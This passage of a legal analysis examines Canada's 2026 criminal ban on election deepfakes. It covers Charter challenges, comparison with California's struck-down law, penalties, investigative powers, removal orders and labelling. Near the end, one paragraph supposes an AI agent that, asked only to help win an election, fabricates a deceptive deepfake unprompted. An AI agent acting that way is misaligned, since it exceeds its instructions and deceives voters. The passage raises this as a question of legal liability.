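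Sorell's objection still applies as tools improve, because even a perfect fake needs an audience. But more realistic fakes probably attract more viewers, as the higher view counts for imitation news photographs in 2025 suggest. The sceptics are probably right that few people see the typical deepfake and even fewer believe it. Their case is weaker for the rare deepfake that is realistic, damaging and released too late for an effective reply. Slovakia's recording had all three features, and the only reason to think it harmless is that nobody has been able to measure its effect.

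Perrault now thinks the debate has focused too narrowly on deepfakes. He told a House committee on 3 November 2026 that deepfakes remained an important risk but that AI's effects on the information environment were "much deeper". In Elections Canada's *Remarks of the Chief Electoral Officer* (2026), he says AI also changes how information reaches people and how they examine it. Voters may not know who is behind a message, why they are receiving it, or which sources a chatbot used to answer a question about a party's platform.

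In the 2025 campaign, for example, false claims about Poilievre's wealth spread without anyone imitating his face or voice. AI-generated articles claimed he had assets of $25 million, and Indian news outlets repeated similar inaccurate figures about him and Carney. The observatory found that chatbots kept giving the false information even after fact-checkers had corrected it.

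## Is the ban compatible with freedom of expression?

Section 480.1 restricts freedom of expression, so the government would have to justify it if somebody challenged it in court. The government would probably succeed in the central case, a convincing fake that somebody passes off as real to sway voters. It would find it harder to defend applying the offence to fakes unconnected to an election and requiring an accused satirist to prove the satire.

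### The constitutional test

Section 2(b) of the Charter guarantees freedom of expression. Courts treat almost any attempt to convey meaning as expression, with violence and threats of violence the main exceptions. The guarantee also covers falsehoods, as Department of Justice Canada's *Section 2(b)* explains. A fabricated video of a party leader conveys meaning, so a law that threatens the video's maker with prison limits expression.

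Section 1 of the Charter allows limits on freedom of expression if they are reasonable and the government can justify them in a free and democratic society. Judges apply a test from the Supreme Court of Canada's *R. v. Oakes*. The law must have a pressing and substantial aim, and it must be rationally connected to that aim, meaning there is some reason to think it will help. It must impair the right as little as reasonably possible, and its benefits must outweigh the damage to the right. The government has to prove all of this on a balance of probabilities.

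Because offenders can go to prison, the ban must also respect section 7 of the Charter, which protects liberty. A law can breach section 7 by being overbroad, meaning it covers some conduct unrelated to its purpose.

### The government's case

The Charter Statement, which the Minister of Justice tabled on 28 April 2026, defends the bill's offences as a group. In it, the Department of Justice Canada argues that the offences capture "only intentional, blameworthy actions", so their effect on expression may be viewed as proportionate. It adds that they typically involve "lower value expression", which puts the electoral system at risk and does little to serve the purposes of protecting free expression: the search for truth, self-development and participation in public affairs.

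Section 2(b) still protects "lower value" expression, but limits on it are easier to justify. The Supreme Court reasoned this way in *R. v. Keegstra (J.)* (1990), the case of an Alberta teacher who taught his pupils antisemitic conspiracy theories. Four of the seven judges upheld the crime of wilfully promoting hatred, partly because hate propaganda contributes so little to the purposes of free expression.

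A court may hesitate to put deepfakes in the same category. Political expression normally gets the strongest protection, and a fake of a party leader is usually political. The government's better argument is that the ban leaves people free to express the same message in other ways. Someone who thinks a leader will cut pensions can say so in speech, in writing or in an obvious parody, even if it is untrue, but can't fabricate a recording of her admitting it. That argument works only if courts narrowly interpret the ban's wording, which covers recordings that falsely represent "anything said". Taken literally, those words also make it a crime for a podcaster to deliberately misquote her in his own voice.

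The Charter Statement gives the deepfake ban little attention. Its examples of measures that may limit expression concern the use of broadcasting stations, contributions to third parties and false statements about the electoral process. It also notes that many of the bill's prohibitions apply only to foreigners, but section 480.1 is not limited to them. The statement doesn't discuss the parody exception, either as a safeguard for satirists or as a burden on them. Government lawyers could still make fuller arguments in court.

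### *Zundel* and the protection of lies

The government can't argue that deepfakes are unprotected simply because they are lies, since the Supreme Court of Canada rejected that argument in *R. v. Zundel* (1992). Ernst Zundel had published a pamphlet, *Did Six Million Really Die?*, which presented the Holocaust as a myth spread by a Jewish conspiracy. A court convicted him under section 181 of the Criminal Code, which made it an offence to wilfully publish news that the publisher knew was false and that was likely to harm "a public interest". The Supreme Court struck down the offence, four to three.

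All seven judges agreed that section 2(b) protects deliberate falsehoods. Justice Beverley McLachlin, writing for the majority, reasoned that a false statement can have value and that it is often hard to be certain what is false. One of her examples was a doctor who exaggerates the spread of an epidemic to persuade people to get vaccinated.

The judges disagreed about whether the government had justified the limit. The offence came from an old English law against slandering the nobility, and the majority found that Parliament had never identified a modern problem for it to solve. Government lawyers suggested that it now served racial tolerance, but the majority refused to let them supply a new purpose decades later. The majority also thought the words "public interest" could cover almost any controversial claim, so fear of prosecution might silence minorities. The dissenting judges would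 have kept the offence but confined it to lies that seriously threatened Charter rights.

*Zundel* mostly supports the government's argument that the ban is a justified limit on expression. Parliament rewrote section 480.1 in response to a specific problem that Perrault and Hogue had described. The section lists the people it protects and the kinds of imitation it forbids. A judge applying it to a deepfake has to decide whether a recording is genuine, which is usually a much narrower question than whether an account of history is true.

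Section 480.1 compares less favourably with section 181 on harm, because section 181 at least required that the lie be likely to injure a public interest, while section 480.1 requires no injury beyond the deception itself. The majority in *Zundel* warned that a general wish to protect people from harm can't justify limiting a Charter right. The government would therefore need to define its aim fairly precisely, for example as preventing people from deceiving voters about what political figures and election officials say and do.

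### *Harper* and the proof of harm

Nobody has shown that a deepfake changed the result of an election, but the government probably doesn't need that proof to justify the ban. In *Harper v. Canada (Attorney General)* (2004), the Supreme Court of Canada heard a challenge to a law that limited people and groups other than parties and candidates to spending $150,000 on election advertising nationally and $3,000 in any one riding. The government admitted that the limits restricted expression, but six of the nine judges held that it had justified them.

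The harm in that case was electoral unfairness, which is difficult to measure, so the majority deferred to Parliament and required only a "reasoned apprehension" of harm. By that standard, experiments in which fakes deceived viewers and damaged politicians' reputations should be enough to show that the ban has a pressing aim.

The Court also upheld a ban on election advertising in the last 20 hours before the polls closed. One aim of that ban was to give people a chance to respond to potentially misleading advertisements. A deepfake released just before the vote raises much the same concern.

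A rational connection is usually easy to prove, and a law that deters only some forgers still helps. A challenger might cite Duff Conacher, co-founder of the campaign group Democracy Watch, who told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Procedure and House Affairs that requiring intent makes a ban on disinformation unenforceable. He said the Chief Electoral Officer and the Commissioner had testified in 2018 that intent was essentially impossible to prove. But his complaint was mainly about false statements under section 482.01, and intent is easier to infer when the accused has fabricated a recording.

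*Harper* is nevertheless an imperfect precedent for a deepfake ban. The spending limits restricted how much people could spend on advertising during campaigns, but did not make particular content a crime. The Supreme Court had been less deferential in *Thomson Newspapers v. Canada* (1998), when it struck down a ban on publishing new opinion polls in the last three days of a campaign. The majority thought Parliament should credit voters with some maturity and intelligence. It also objected that the ban suppressed accurate polls along with bad ones. The government could fairly say that a ban on fakes does not have this problem.

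### Does the offence cover too much?

A challenger would probably concentrate on minimal impairment, and begin by arguing that the ban doesn't require an electoral purpose. A man who clones his MP's voice to give himself a job reference appears to have committed an offence under an elections statute. If the law's purpose is to protect elections, it is overbroad under the Department of Justice Canada's definition, because it captures "some conduct that bears no relation to the law's purpose". One such case can be enough, because the Supreme Court held in *Canada v. Bedford* (2013), which struck down several prostitution offences, that a law can breach section 7 through its effect on a single person.

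The government could answer by describing the purpose more broadly, as protecting public trust in what political figures appear to say. An investment scam that uses a party leader's face would then be relevant to that purpose, because it makes genuine recordings of the leader harder to trust. But a fake job reference in a politician's voice, heard by one employer, would still have little to do with it. A broader purpose would also be closer to the general protection from harm that the Court rejected in *Zundel*.

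A better solution would be for a court to interpret the offence more narrowly, reading "intent to mislead" as intent to mislead the public or voters, as the government's backgrounder describes it. When a statute is genuinely ambiguous, Canadian judges prefer the meaning that respects the Charter. If they found the wording too clear for that, they could add the limit as a constitutional remedy and leave the rest of the ban in force.

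The ban's year-round application is less of a problem. Challengers could cite the Supreme Court's 2025 decision on an Ontario law that limited political advertising by outside groups for a full year before an election. The judges struck it down five to four, as Schmitz (2025) reported in *Split SCC strikes down 3rd-party political ad spending limits...*. But the decision rested on the right to vote rather than freedom of expression, according to Li (2025), in *Supreme Court concludes limits on third-party spending...*. Ontario had used the Charter's notwithstanding clause, which lets legislatures override some rights, including freedom of expression but not the right to vote.

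A spending limit also reduces the honest argument that voters hear, and a longer limit reduces it further. Voters lose much less when the law keeps them from seeing fakes meant to pass as real. Deception about an MP's words can also do lasting damage in a year without an election. The length of the ban mainly adds to the first objection, because a fake posted three years before a vote is more likely to be unrelated to an election.

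People who joke about politics have more to fear from a law that can send them to prison. The majority in *Zundel* called prosecution for an indictable offence, the more serious kind, "the most draconian of sanctions" and worried that people would stay silent to avoid it. The government can reply that section 480.1 requires proof of intent and that a judge doesn't have to send anyone to prison. But those safeguards apply in court, and they may be less reassuring to an amateur who gets a letter from an investigator and can't afford a lawyer.

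The last objection is that labels or lawsuits would restrict speech less. Canada's minimal impairment test doesn't require the mildest possible measure, because courts also ask whether the alternative would achieve the aim. A defamation suit can take years, and because it protects reputations, it offers little against a flattering fake. A labelling rule wouldn't stop a forger who ignored it. Tenove told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Procedure and House Affairs that labels might help but weren't essential, because the core problem was misleading content rather than the use of AI.

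Rebuttals are the least restrictive alternative, and they work best when there is time for them. But a denial may not reach everyone who saw the fake, and in some experiments fakes influenced people who knew or suspected that the content wasn't real. The government should therefore be able to defend having a ban, though it would be harder to defend every case the present wording covers.

### The 2021 ruling on accidental falsehoods

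An Ontario judge has already struck down one falsehood offence in the Canada Elections Act, the section 91 ban on certain false statements about candidates and other political figures. The ban dates back to 1908, and for most of its history it applied only to people who knew the statement was false. Parliament deleted the word "knowingly" when it rewrote the section in 2018.

The Canadian Constitution Foundation, a charity that litigates over rights, challenged the new version without needing a prosecution. Nobody had ever been convicted under section 91 or its predecessors. A group might be able to challenge section 480.1 without a prosecution too.

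*Why a Canadian Law Prohibiting False Statements...* (Gaumond, 2021) explains that the dispute narrowed to whether the section applied only to people who knew their statements were false. The Attorney General conceded that the government couldn't justify punishing accidental falsehoods, but argued that the section implicitly required knowledge. The judge, Breese Davies, disagreed because other sections of the same act explicitly included that requirement. An affidavit from the Commissioner's office also weakened the government's case by suggesting that investigators would pursue people who were merely reckless about the truth. On 19 February 2021, Davies struck the provision down in *Canadian Constitution Foundation v. Canada*. Parliament restored the knowledge requirement later that year.

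Gaumond, who later testified about Bill C-25, had predicted a few months before the ruling that a challenge was unlikely to succeed. She noted that the decision left other questions open, including whether section 91 should have a satire exception like the one in section 480.1.

A challenger could try the same argument against the deepfake ban. Section 482.01, which Parliament enacted at the same time, expressly requires knowledge of falsity, but section 480.1 has no such express requirement. On Davies's reasoning, the difference suggests that section 480.1 doesn't require knowledge.

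But the two offences require different intentions. Section 91 required an intention to affect the election result, which a person can have while sincerely repeating something false. If the deepfake ban's "intent to mislead" means an intent to mislead people about authenticity, the ban doesn't cover honest mistakes, because nobody can try to pass off a recording as genuine unless they believe, or at least suspect, that it isn't. In that case, the 2021 ruling supports the ban's validity.

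If an intent to mislead about anything is enough, somebody who shares a deepfake she believes is real, but lies about when it was filmed, could be guilty without knowing it was fake. The Attorney General conceded in 2021 that the Charter doesn't allow Parliament to punish unknowing falsehoods about candidates, so it would be awkward to defend that result here. The ruling comes from a trial court and doesn't bind judges in other provinces, but it gives them a good reason to choose the narrower meaning.

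It also limits what Parliament can do about Conacher's complaint. Removing the intent requirement would make the ban easier to enforce, but the ban would then probably not survive a challenge.

### The burden on the accused satirist

Section 11(d) of the Charter guarantees the presumption of innocence. A law limits that right if a court could convict someone despite a reasonable doubt about guilt. According to Department of Justice Canada's *Section 11(d)*, the words "to establish" usually indicate that a law does this. The parody exception uses the same verb, yet the department's Charter Statement surprisingly discussed section 11 only in relation to monetary penalties.

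The exception almost certainly limits the presumption of innocence, because a judge who thinks a video is as likely to be manifestly satire as not must convict despite having a reasonable doubt. The government would then have to justify the accused's burden of proof under section 1. Courts have upheld some rules of this kind, according to the Centre for Constitutional Studies' *Section 11(d)*.

*Oakes* is an argument against making the accused prove the exception, though not a very strong one. The narcotics law in that case presumed an intention to sell, a central part of the crime, and required the accused to disprove it. The Supreme Court found this irrational because possession of a small quantity doesn't suggest an intention to sell. Section 480.1 has no such presumption, so the prosecution must prove the intent to mislead before the exception matters.

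*Keegstra* is the government's best precedent. People accused of promoting hatred have a defence if they "establish" that their statements were true. The majority agreed that having to prove this limited the presumption of innocence, but upheld the requirement. The prosecution had already proved that the accused meant to promote hatred, and the judges thought that acquitting on a mere doubt about truth would let too much harmful speech go unpunished.

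The same argument is weaker for parody. A statement used to stir up hatred can do great harm even if it is true, so the truth defence in *Keegstra* was something of a concession by Parliament. A fake that is clearly satire does little or none of the harm section 480.1 is meant to prevent. Whether a video is satire therefore bears much more directly on whether its maker did anything wrong, and a court should be less willing to convict when it is unsure whether the video is satire.

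The government also had a milder option. In *R. v. Laba* (1994), the Supreme Court considered an offence of trading in ore containing precious metals, which applied unless the accused proved they were entitled to do so. The Court accepted that the accused should have to produce some evidence, because they were best placed to have it, but found no need to make them prove their case. It removed the word "establishes" from the offence and instead required them to point to evidence that raised a reasonable doubt.

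The burden of proof on the accused is probably the part of section 480.1 most likely to fail a Charter challenge. If it did, a court could change the burden, as the Supreme Court did in *Laba*, and leave the ban in force. This would work well for satire, because a comedian would only have to produce some evidence that the deepfake was satire, and the prosecution would then have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the exception didn't apply.

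### Why California's law failed

American courts have been less favorable to laws of this kind. Kohls sued over two California laws in September 2024, after the state's governor publicly rebuked his parody of Kamala Harris. In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California struck down one of them, AB 2839.

AB 2839 covered digitally made or altered recordings that a reasonable person would mistake for authentic. The recordings also had to be likely to harm a candidate's reputation or chances, or to falsely undermine confidence in an election result. Satirists could publish them only with a disclaimer, and anyone who received a forbidden recording could sue.

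Mendez applied strict scrutiny, the most demanding test in American constitutional law, because AB 2839 regulated speech according to its content. It also discriminated by viewpoint, since it covered fakes that harmed candidates but not fakes that helped them. He accepted that California had a compelling interest in protecting elections, and mentioned the New Hampshire robocall as an example of the danger. But the state had to use the least restrictive means available, and he thought it hadn't, because it could have relied on existing remedies such as defamation suits, targeted only lies about how to vote, or encouraged fact-checking. He also found the law unconstitutionally vague.

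The required disclaimers also failed. According to *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a page by Kohls's lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, Mendez thought the disclaimers would "kill the joke".

The other law, AB 2655, required large online platforms to block deceptive election content. Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025) reports that Mendez ruled against it on 5 August 2025, three weeks before his decision on AB 2839. MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law* reports that he found it conflicted with Section 230, a federal statute that shields platforms from liability for what users post. California appealed in September 2025. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute dates the state's opening brief to January 2026 and the challengers' reply, which defended the AB 2655 ruling, to March.

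Section 480.1 avoids some of AB 2839's defects. It covers flattering fakes as well as damaging ones, doesn't let every offended viewer sue, and doesn't require comedians to add a disclaimer. It would still have trouble in an American court because it singles out deceptive content about political figures. Judge Mendez held that a lie doesn't lose constitutional protection just because it was intended to deceive.

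Under section 1 of the Charter, a Canadian court would ask whether Parliament had chosen from a range of reasonable options. That gives Parliament more room than American strict scrutiny, which requires the least restrictive option. Canada's Supreme Court has upheld a hate propaganda offence and limits on independent election spending, both of which American courts would ordinarily strike down.

*Kohls v. Bonta* could still influence a Canadian case, because judges there often consider foreign rulings that don't bind them. A challenger could cite the narrower alternatives Mendez listed, especially a ban limited to lies about voting. The government could point out that Mendez accepted that political deepfakes endanger elections, even though he rejected California's law.

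## Penalties, investigation and removal

A person who makes or spreads a deceptive deepfake of a protected person risks up to five years in prison. That may deter a campaign worker in Ottawa, but the Commissioner can do little to stop a fake while people are still watching it. In 2026 Parliament let her summon witnesses and impose larger administrative fines, but neither change applies to the deepfake ban.

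Timing is the main difficulty. Perrault told the Senate Standing Committee on Legal and Constitutional Affairs about a deepfake that circulated in Ireland on the eve of a presidential election and showed the frontrunner resigning. Suppose an anonymous account posts a realistic deepfake of a party leader quitting the race at nine on the Saturday evening before a Canadian federal election, which normally falls on a Monday. Her campaign complains to the Commissioner within the hour.

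### From complaint to charge

Without that complaint, the Commissioner might not hear about the video in time. The act lets her investigate on her own initiative, but her deputy, Michael Bisson, told the senators that the office doesn't conduct "active monitoring". It acts on complaints and on referrals from Elections Canada. Bisson told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Procedure and House Affairs that staff assess each one against a set of criteria to decide which cases deserve investigators' time and what outcome to seek. Simard said that some people receive only an information letter or a warning.

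The act requires the Commissioner to notify the person under investigation in writing as soon as feasible, unless notice might hinder the inquiry. In this example, she cannot notify anyone until her investigators find out who runs the account, which usually means getting records from the platform and then perhaps from an internet provider.

To start a prosecution, the Commissioner of Canada Elections needs reasonable grounds to believe that somebody committed the offence. Chief Electoral Officer Stéphane Perrault appoints her, but she makes enforcement decisions independently of him. Anyone else who wants to prosecute, including a party leader shown in a deepfake, needs written consent from the Director of Public Prosecutions, who heads the federal prosecution service.

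The Government of Canada's text sets no time limit for charges under section 480.1, but a six-year limit for the act's strict liability offences. Investigators could charge the maker of the video a decade later if he revealed his identity or came to Canada, though the platform might have deleted its records by then.

### What a conviction can cost

Prosecutors can proceed by summary conviction, the simpler procedure for less serious cases, or by indictment. The table compares the maximum penalties on conviction in the Government of Canada's text with the administrative penalties that Parliament raised in 2026.

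| Route | Highest fine | Longest prison term | Available for a deepfake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary conviction | $20,000 | One year | Yes |
| Conviction on indictment | $50,000 | Five years | Yes |
| Administrative penalty, individual | $25,000 | None | No |
| Administrative penalty, corporation or other entity | $100,000 | None | No |

A judge can impose both a fine and a prison term. Because the maximum prison term is five years, an accused person has a Charter right to a jury trial if prosecutors proceed by indictment.

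Parliament did not change the maximum criminal penalties in 2026, but it raised the maximum administrative penalties more than sixteenfold. According to Department of Justice Canada, these had been $1,500 for individuals and $5,000 for entities. As a result, a campaign's official agent who files a financial return late can now face a larger fine than a forger sentenced on summary conviction, although only the forger can go to prison.

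Under the Government of Canada's text, the court can also order community service, compensation for anyone who suffered damage, and any reasonable measure to ensure compliance with the act. Such a measure could presumably include deleting the video. A court can have a party struck off the register for certain financial offences, but not for an offence under section 480.1.

If a candidate or their official agent commits the offence, it counts as a "corrupt practice". Under the Government of Canada's text, a person convicted of a corrupt practice cannot be elected to the House of Commons or sit in it for seven years. This ban probably deters candidates more than any of the fines, but it doesn't extend to campaign managers or volunteers, who are more likely to make a deepfake.

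### Why the new administrative fines don't apply

The Commissioner cannot use her new fines against deepfakes, although a listener at the House committee on 7 May could reasonably have thought she could, because the same bill contained both the fines and the deepfake ban. Anita Vandenbeld told the committee that criminal cases can outlast more than one election, and asked whether administrative penalties were quicker. Simard said they were, citing the ability to compel witnesses and documents.

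However, the Commissioner can impose these penalties only for breaches listed in section 508.1. The Government of Canada's text lists everything in Parts 16, 17 and 18 of the act, which deal with political communications, third parties and campaign finance. It also names some individual sections, such as the new rule against signing several candidates' nomination papers. Section 480.1 is in Part 19 and isn't named. The list also leaves out section 481, on misleading publications, and section 482.01, on false statements about voting. It was the same in the consolidated act current to 19 October 2026.

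A deepfake case must go through the criminal courts unless the person accepts a warning or an agreement. The criminal standard of proof applies even to a fake that reached a few hundred people and might deserve only a modest fine.

The new summons power has the same limit. Section 510.002 lets the Commissioner order people, without first asking a judge, to testify on oath, preserve documents or hand them over. But the amending act confines this power to investigations of whether someone committed "a violation referred to in section 508.1". The Commissioner therefore cannot use the power, which Simard gave as a reason for speed, to investigate a deepfake.

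A deepfake can lead to an administrative fine in two indirect ways. First, under Parts 16 and 17, election advertisements by parties, candidates and third parties must generally identify who authorised them. If a campaign pays to promote a deepfake and leaves that information out, the Commissioner can fine it for the omission. Second, breaking a compliance agreement is a listed violation. These agreements are settlements between the Commissioner and somebody she believes has committed an offence or is likely to commit one.

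She probably couldn't use the missing information as a pretext to summon witnesses about the deepfake. In *R. v. Jarvis* (2002), a tax case, the Supreme Court held that officials can't use their audit powers to compel evidence once their main purpose is to establish criminal liability. A court would probably apply similar reasoning here.

Adding section 480.1 to the list would make small cases faster and cheaper to resolve. But the Commissioner could then fine people for political expression without a trial, and satirists would have to make their case to the official who had accused them. Parliament's decision to leave the section off the list is therefore defensible, although it gives the Commissioner few options between a warning and a criminal charge.

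### Getting evidence

To compel testimony or records in a deepfake case, the Commissioner has to ask a judge for an order. The judge must have reasonable grounds to believe that someone has broken the act or is about to, and that the witness probably has information that would provide evidence of it. The order can require the witness to testify on oath, answer questions in writing, or preserve and hand over records. Parliament added the express power over records in 2026. The order applies anywhere in Canada.

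Witnesses can't refuse to answer because the answer may incriminate them, but prosecutors generally can't use their testimony against them, except in cases of lying under oath or obstructing the investigation. The judge normally notifies the witness before the hearing. If notice would compromise the investigation, the judge can hear the application in the witness's absence and forbid anyone to reveal it.

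The judge can't make such an order against the person under investigation. In the example, investigators could use an order to question the designer who edited the leader's video while they regarded him only as a witness. If they came to suspect him, they would have to stop using the order against him. This limit protects the right to silence, but it makes an offence that depends on intent much harder to investigate, because the best evidence is often on the suspect's own phone.

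Investigators can still try to seize the phone. The act treats them as public officers for the part of the Criminal Code on search warrants and production orders, which require a person or company to hand over documents or data. They need judicial approval for these too. If the platform keeps its records abroad, investigators may also need the platform's cooperation or a foreign government's help.

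The 2026 act lets the Commissioner share information from an investigation with a foreign government or an international organisation if doing so may help her own investigation or one into similar conduct under foreign law. She and the recipient must first have an arrangement that keeps the information confidential and limits its use. The provision covers only what she may disclose, so it doesn't oblige anyone abroad to answer her, and a government that commissioned a deepfake is unlikely to cooperate.

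### Stopping the video before Monday

An injunction is the Commissioner's only way to get a court to stop a deepfake's distribution before a trial. She can apply for one only during an election period, which lasts about five to seven weeks. A deepfake that ruins an MP's reputation two years before a vote is illegal, but the act doesn't let her seek an injunction against it.

The court must consider the seriousness of the conduct, the fairness of the election and the public interest. Each person or entity named in the application must normally receive at least 48 hours' notice. If the Commissioner gave notice as soon as the video appeared on Saturday evening, the 48 hours would end on Monday evening, when voting would be almost over. The fake recording in Slovakia and the robocall in New Hampshire, both real cases, also appeared about two days before the vote.

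A judge can waive the notice if the matter is urgent enough, and a fake resignation video posted two days before an election should qualify. The Commissioner's lawyers would still have to prepare evidence that the video was fake and find a judge on a Sunday. Meanwhile, other people could download the video and post copies.

It is also unclear whom the injunction would bind. The court can order anyone named in the application to stop doing something that appears contrary to the act, or to do something the act requires. The anonymous poster is an obvious target but may ignore an order or never see it. The platform is easier to find, but hosting the video doesn't appear contrary to section 480.1 unless the platform intends to mislead, and nothing in the act requires it to remove the video.

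The leader could instead sue for defamation and ask for a court order against the platform. In *Google v. Equustek* (2017), a dispute about counterfeit goods, the Supreme Court upheld a similar order that made Google remove a company's websites from its search results, although nobody had accused Google of wrongdoing. But Canadian judges are reluctant to restrict speech before a trial, and she too would have to find a judge that weekend.

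A compliance agreement could work more quickly, but only if the poster were known and willing, as a volunteer who panicked after posting a fake might be. The agreement can contain any terms the Commissioner considers necessary, including a payment, so it could require the poster to delete the video and publish a correction. He would have to consent to the agreement being published, and nobody could prosecute him for the video while he kept to the terms.

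In practice, the quickest step is for the Commissioner's office to ask the platform to remove the video. Perrault told the senators that his agency, by contrast, typically informs platforms of false statements about voting without asking them to take anything down. He said some platforms had responded very quickly when told, for example, that a post gave the wrong polling day.

Platforms can refuse, however. "I have no authority to compel," Perrault said. Before the 2025 election, he asked the large companies how they would handle false information and published the replies some of them sent. He said people now use many more platforms, which makes it harder to work with them all. The Commissioner can't order a removal either. The Government of Canada lists her main enforcement measures as investigations, prosecutions, compliance agreements, notices of violation and undertakings.

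### British Columbia's removal power

British Columbia's *Bill 11* (2023) amended the province's Election Act to give the chief electoral officer more authority over provincial elections.

The provincial rules forbid misrepresentation and several kinds of false statement. The journalist Bob Mackin reports that the forbidden statements include those about candidates' withdrawals, election officials, how people vote, and the results. A false statement can bring a fine of up to $20,000. The chief electoral officer, Anton Boegman, can order a person or organisation to stop, and anyone who disobeys faces a fine of up to $50,000 a day. The rules don't cover parody, satire, or most political argument.

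The changes also apply to platforms. When the government proposed them, the Fraser Valley News Network described a power to require digital platforms that publish election advertising to remove "non-compliant content" within a specified time. That description covers a company like Meta more clearly than a small forum that sells no political advertising.

There is little public record of the power being used so far, and no removal order against a political deepfake seems to have attracted attention. One reported case under the province's election rules shows how slow a full investigation can be. Greer (2026) reported in April that Elections BC, the provincial election agency, had found that the party BC United took no steps to verify allegations in an advertising campaign. The party disputed its role and said an invoice for the work appeared to be fabricated. Greer's report came more than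 19 months after the party abandoned its election campaign in August 2024.

Elections BC also relies on corrections. It keeps a public register of disinformation about provincial elections. Global News' *Elections BC report pushes back against ‘false narratives’ over 2024 provincial vote* describes a report Boegman issued to answer claims about the 2024 election. Unlike the federal Commissioner's office, Elections BC has staff trained to monitor social media.

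Chris Tenove proposed giving the federal Commissioner an equivalent removal power. In the Centre for the Study of Democratic Institutions' *House of Commons Testimony*, he pointed out that neither the Commissioner nor Perrault could require the "prompt removal" of illegal impersonations or false claims about the electoral process. He supported passing the bill, but compared it to a security patch for software that needed a larger update. Parliament passed the bill without the removal power he proposed.

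His argument is strong for the resignation video. The leader can deny it right away, the harm is immediate, and punishing the maker a year later would be too late to correct the record for voters. A daily fine would also give the platform a reason to answer the Commissioner's call on a Saturday night.

But many cases would be less obvious. A politician caught on a genuine recording could say it was a deepfake and ask the Commissioner to remove it. She would have to decide within hours whether to believe him, and detection software isn't reliable enough to settle the question. If she wrongly believed him, her order would deny voters true information just before an election. Satire would cause similar trouble, because those cases take her office longer.

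Platforms might also remove too much. If a company risks a large fine for keeping a video but no penalty for deleting it, the company has little reason to defend a user's joke. A removal order would directly limit expression, and the government would have to justify that limit under the Charter. The order would do little about copies sent through private messages or hosted by a company with no business in Canada.

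These objections are better reasons to limit a removal power than to reject it. Parliament could require a judge, on call throughout the campaign, to approve each order, and let anyone affected challenge it the next day. It could also confine orders to recordings that the Commissioner has strong evidence are fake, and require her to publish each order. Needing a judge's approval would delay removals slightly, but that seems reasonable when a mistake could hide a genuine scandal from voters.

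### Who could face charges

The easiest person to prosecute is someone in Canada who posted the video under their real name and discussed the plan with friends. An anonymous maker is just as guilty, but investigators have to link the account to a person and then show that this person, rather than someone else in the house, made or posted the fake.

The offence also applies to people abroad. Senator Paula Simons told Simard that Alberta was being "flooded" with foreign deepfakes meant to encourage separatism, and asked what Canada could do about them in a federal election. Simard said her office could do its work and promised details in writing, but didn't explain at the hearing how it would reach a suspect overseas. Extradition usually requires the conduct to be a crime in both countries, so an offender abroad may face little risk unless they travel to Canada.

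Platforms distribute deepfakes on a huge scale, but they rarely intend to mislead anyone. A company that knows a particular video is fake and leaves it up is at greater legal risk. A prosecutor could argue that some viewers were certain to be deceived, and that the company therefore intended that result. But Canadian criminal law generally requires proof that a senior officer of the company was at fault, not just that a moderator ignored a complaint. The company would also argue that it wanted to host users' posts and didn't care whether people believed them, and that defence would probably succeed.

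Platforms face more legal risk from the rules on advertising. The 2026 act extended a ban on selling certain foreign people and organisations space for election advertising, so that it also covers partisan advertising. A company that knowingly sold them space for a partisan deepfake could break that rule even if it didn't intend to mislead anyone. An investment scam that only uses a leader's face is less likely to count as partisan advertising.

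The maker of a general-purpose image or voice generator is in much the same position as a platform. Its software may produce the fake, but the company normally does not know what the user intends. Liability is more plausible if the company knowingly helps a particular customer deceive voters or encourages people to do so. The 2026 act allows the Commissioner to take action against people who knowingly aid an offence, and against those who counsel one even if nobody commits it.

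AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, make it harder to establish intent. If a user tells an agent to fake a leader's resignation and post it as real, the user has caused the fake and intends to mislead. If the user asks only for help winning an election and the agent makes the fake without being told to, the user may not have intended to deceive anyone. Tenove suggested that MPs consider wording to hold people responsible when they use agents for prohibited activities. The act contains no such rule for deepfakes.

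Section 480.1 applies only to a "person", which complicates its use against groups. The act treats political parties and riding associations as persons in court proceedings and attributes to them what their officers and certain agents do within their authority, so a party could face charges over a deepfake that its officers approved. The act also treats unincorporated third-party groups as persons, but only for certain offences that don't include section 480.1.

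Section 481, which also covers an "entity", avoids that problem when the group makes the video look like official campaign material. But subsection 500(5), which sets the punishment for both offences, refers only to "every person" who is guilty. A group's lawyer could argue that Parliament made it possible to convict an unincorporated entity but forgot to provide a punishment. A court would probably try to avoid such an odd result, but it would have to read "person" more broadly in one section than in the other.

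### Enforcement since June 2026

No charge, compliance agreement or detailed official guidance under the new section 480.1 appears to have become public by early December 2026. The offence was less than six months old and had not been tested in a general election.

The Commissioner has announced other measures in that time, including two administrative penalties against campaigns' official agents, published on 28 July (Commissioner of Canada Elections, 2026). One agent had missed the deadline for a financial return from a 2024 by-election. The administrative system handles this kind of breach well because officials need only check whether the document arrived on time.

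No deepfake cases have been announced, but people may still have complained. The act generally forbids the Commissioner to disclose information about an investigation, including the names of the complainant and the suspect, although she can make an exception in the public interest. A complaint that ended with a removal or a warning letter might never become public.

Simard's office may also have limited time for deepfakes. When Senator Pat Duncan asked in May whether it had the capacity to enforce all the new rules, Simard said an assessment was under way. She expected the main additional work to come from the parties' privacy rules and from nomination and leadership races.

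## Labels for synthetic content

Perrault and Hogue also recommended a labelling rule, which Parliament left out of the 2026 act. The rule would require a visible notice, called a transparency label, saying that AI made or altered the content, but wouldn't forbid the content itself. It would apply to anyone who uses synthetic content in the situations it covers, whether or not the content deceives anybody, while the ban in section 480.1 applies only to people who intend to mislead.

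Suppose a party runs an advertisement with an AI-generated picture of patients lying on the floor of a hospital corridor, and prints "AI-generated image" across the top. The party has complied with any sensible labelling rule, and it hasn't broken section 480.1 because the picture shows no protected person. If the party removes the notice, many viewers will think the picture is real, and a labelling rule would apply even though the ban still doesn't.

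If an anonymous account posted an unlabelled fake of a party leader quitting the race, the ban would cover it. A labelling rule might too, but it would add little. A forger willing to risk five years in prison won't add a label just because the law requires one, and investigators would still have to find him. A labelling offence would be easier to prove, since it needn't require an intent to mislead, but the rule would mostly affect parties, candidates and groups that campaign under their own names.

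### Perrault's case and the government's answer

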